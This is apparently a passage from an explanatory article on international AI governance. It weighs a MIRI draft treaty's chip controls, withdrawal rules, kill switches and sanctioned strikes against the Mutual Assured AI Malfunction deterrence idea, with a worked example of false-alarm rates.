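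Control over chip sales would give members more power over outsiders. Under the MIRI draft, members could buy AI chips for monitored data centers, while outsiders normally couldn't buy the chips or the machines that make them. Most countries depend on imported chips, so they would have good reason to join, though China would be harder to pressure.

Cutting off chips also works slowly, because a country can keep using its existing chips for several years. A government that threw out the inspectors and took over a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, when sanctions would hardly have begun. Sanctions would deter that government only if it expected the later harm from them to outweigh its gains from the model.

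The right to withdraw raises the same problem. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government that left to race ahead on AI would have little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons.

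Faster penalties are possible. The MIRI researchers mention switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's AI chips. Countries could also put important data centers in a third country, which could seize them after a breach. Either method would remove most of the advantage of withdrawing suddenly. But a rival could misuse a switch in an unrelated dispute, and hackers might find a way to trigger it. Governments that rely on AI for their armies or power grids would probably refuse to connect those systems to such a switch.

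### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can deter each other without a treaty. They expect a state that saw a rival seeking AI dominance to sabotage the attempt. It could secretly interfere with training, launch open cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers. Because each side expects this, both should be deterred from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

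This form of restraint doesn't require consensus on AI safety. A government that saw no risk of losing control of AI might still hold back for fear of an attack, and its rival might threaten one only for fear of losing the race.

The main objection is that such threats could cause the war they are supposed to prevent. AI progress has no clear equivalent of a missile launch, so a government would have to judge from uncertain evidence whether its rival had gone too far. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that the rival has a secret project, and that intelligence services would detect a real project 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About half of all alarms would then be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would often attack a country that had kept its word. The rival might also hide or scatter its data centers for protection,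 which would make the evidence worse.

The MIRI draft tries to limit these dangers while keeping the threat of force. It authorizes "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. A state taking such action would have to explain what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. But the country under attack would have to believe the explanation during the attack. The draft's precedents include strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center in the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would be far more dangerous.

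Better monitoring would reduce the risk. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 0.5%, only about one alarm in ten would be false. The MIRI researchers' staged plan therefore starts with steps that don't yet limit anyone. The United States and China would open secure lines between their AI officials, confidentially tell each other each year where their data centers are, and give notice before large training runs. They could send these notices through the incident channel they announced in September.
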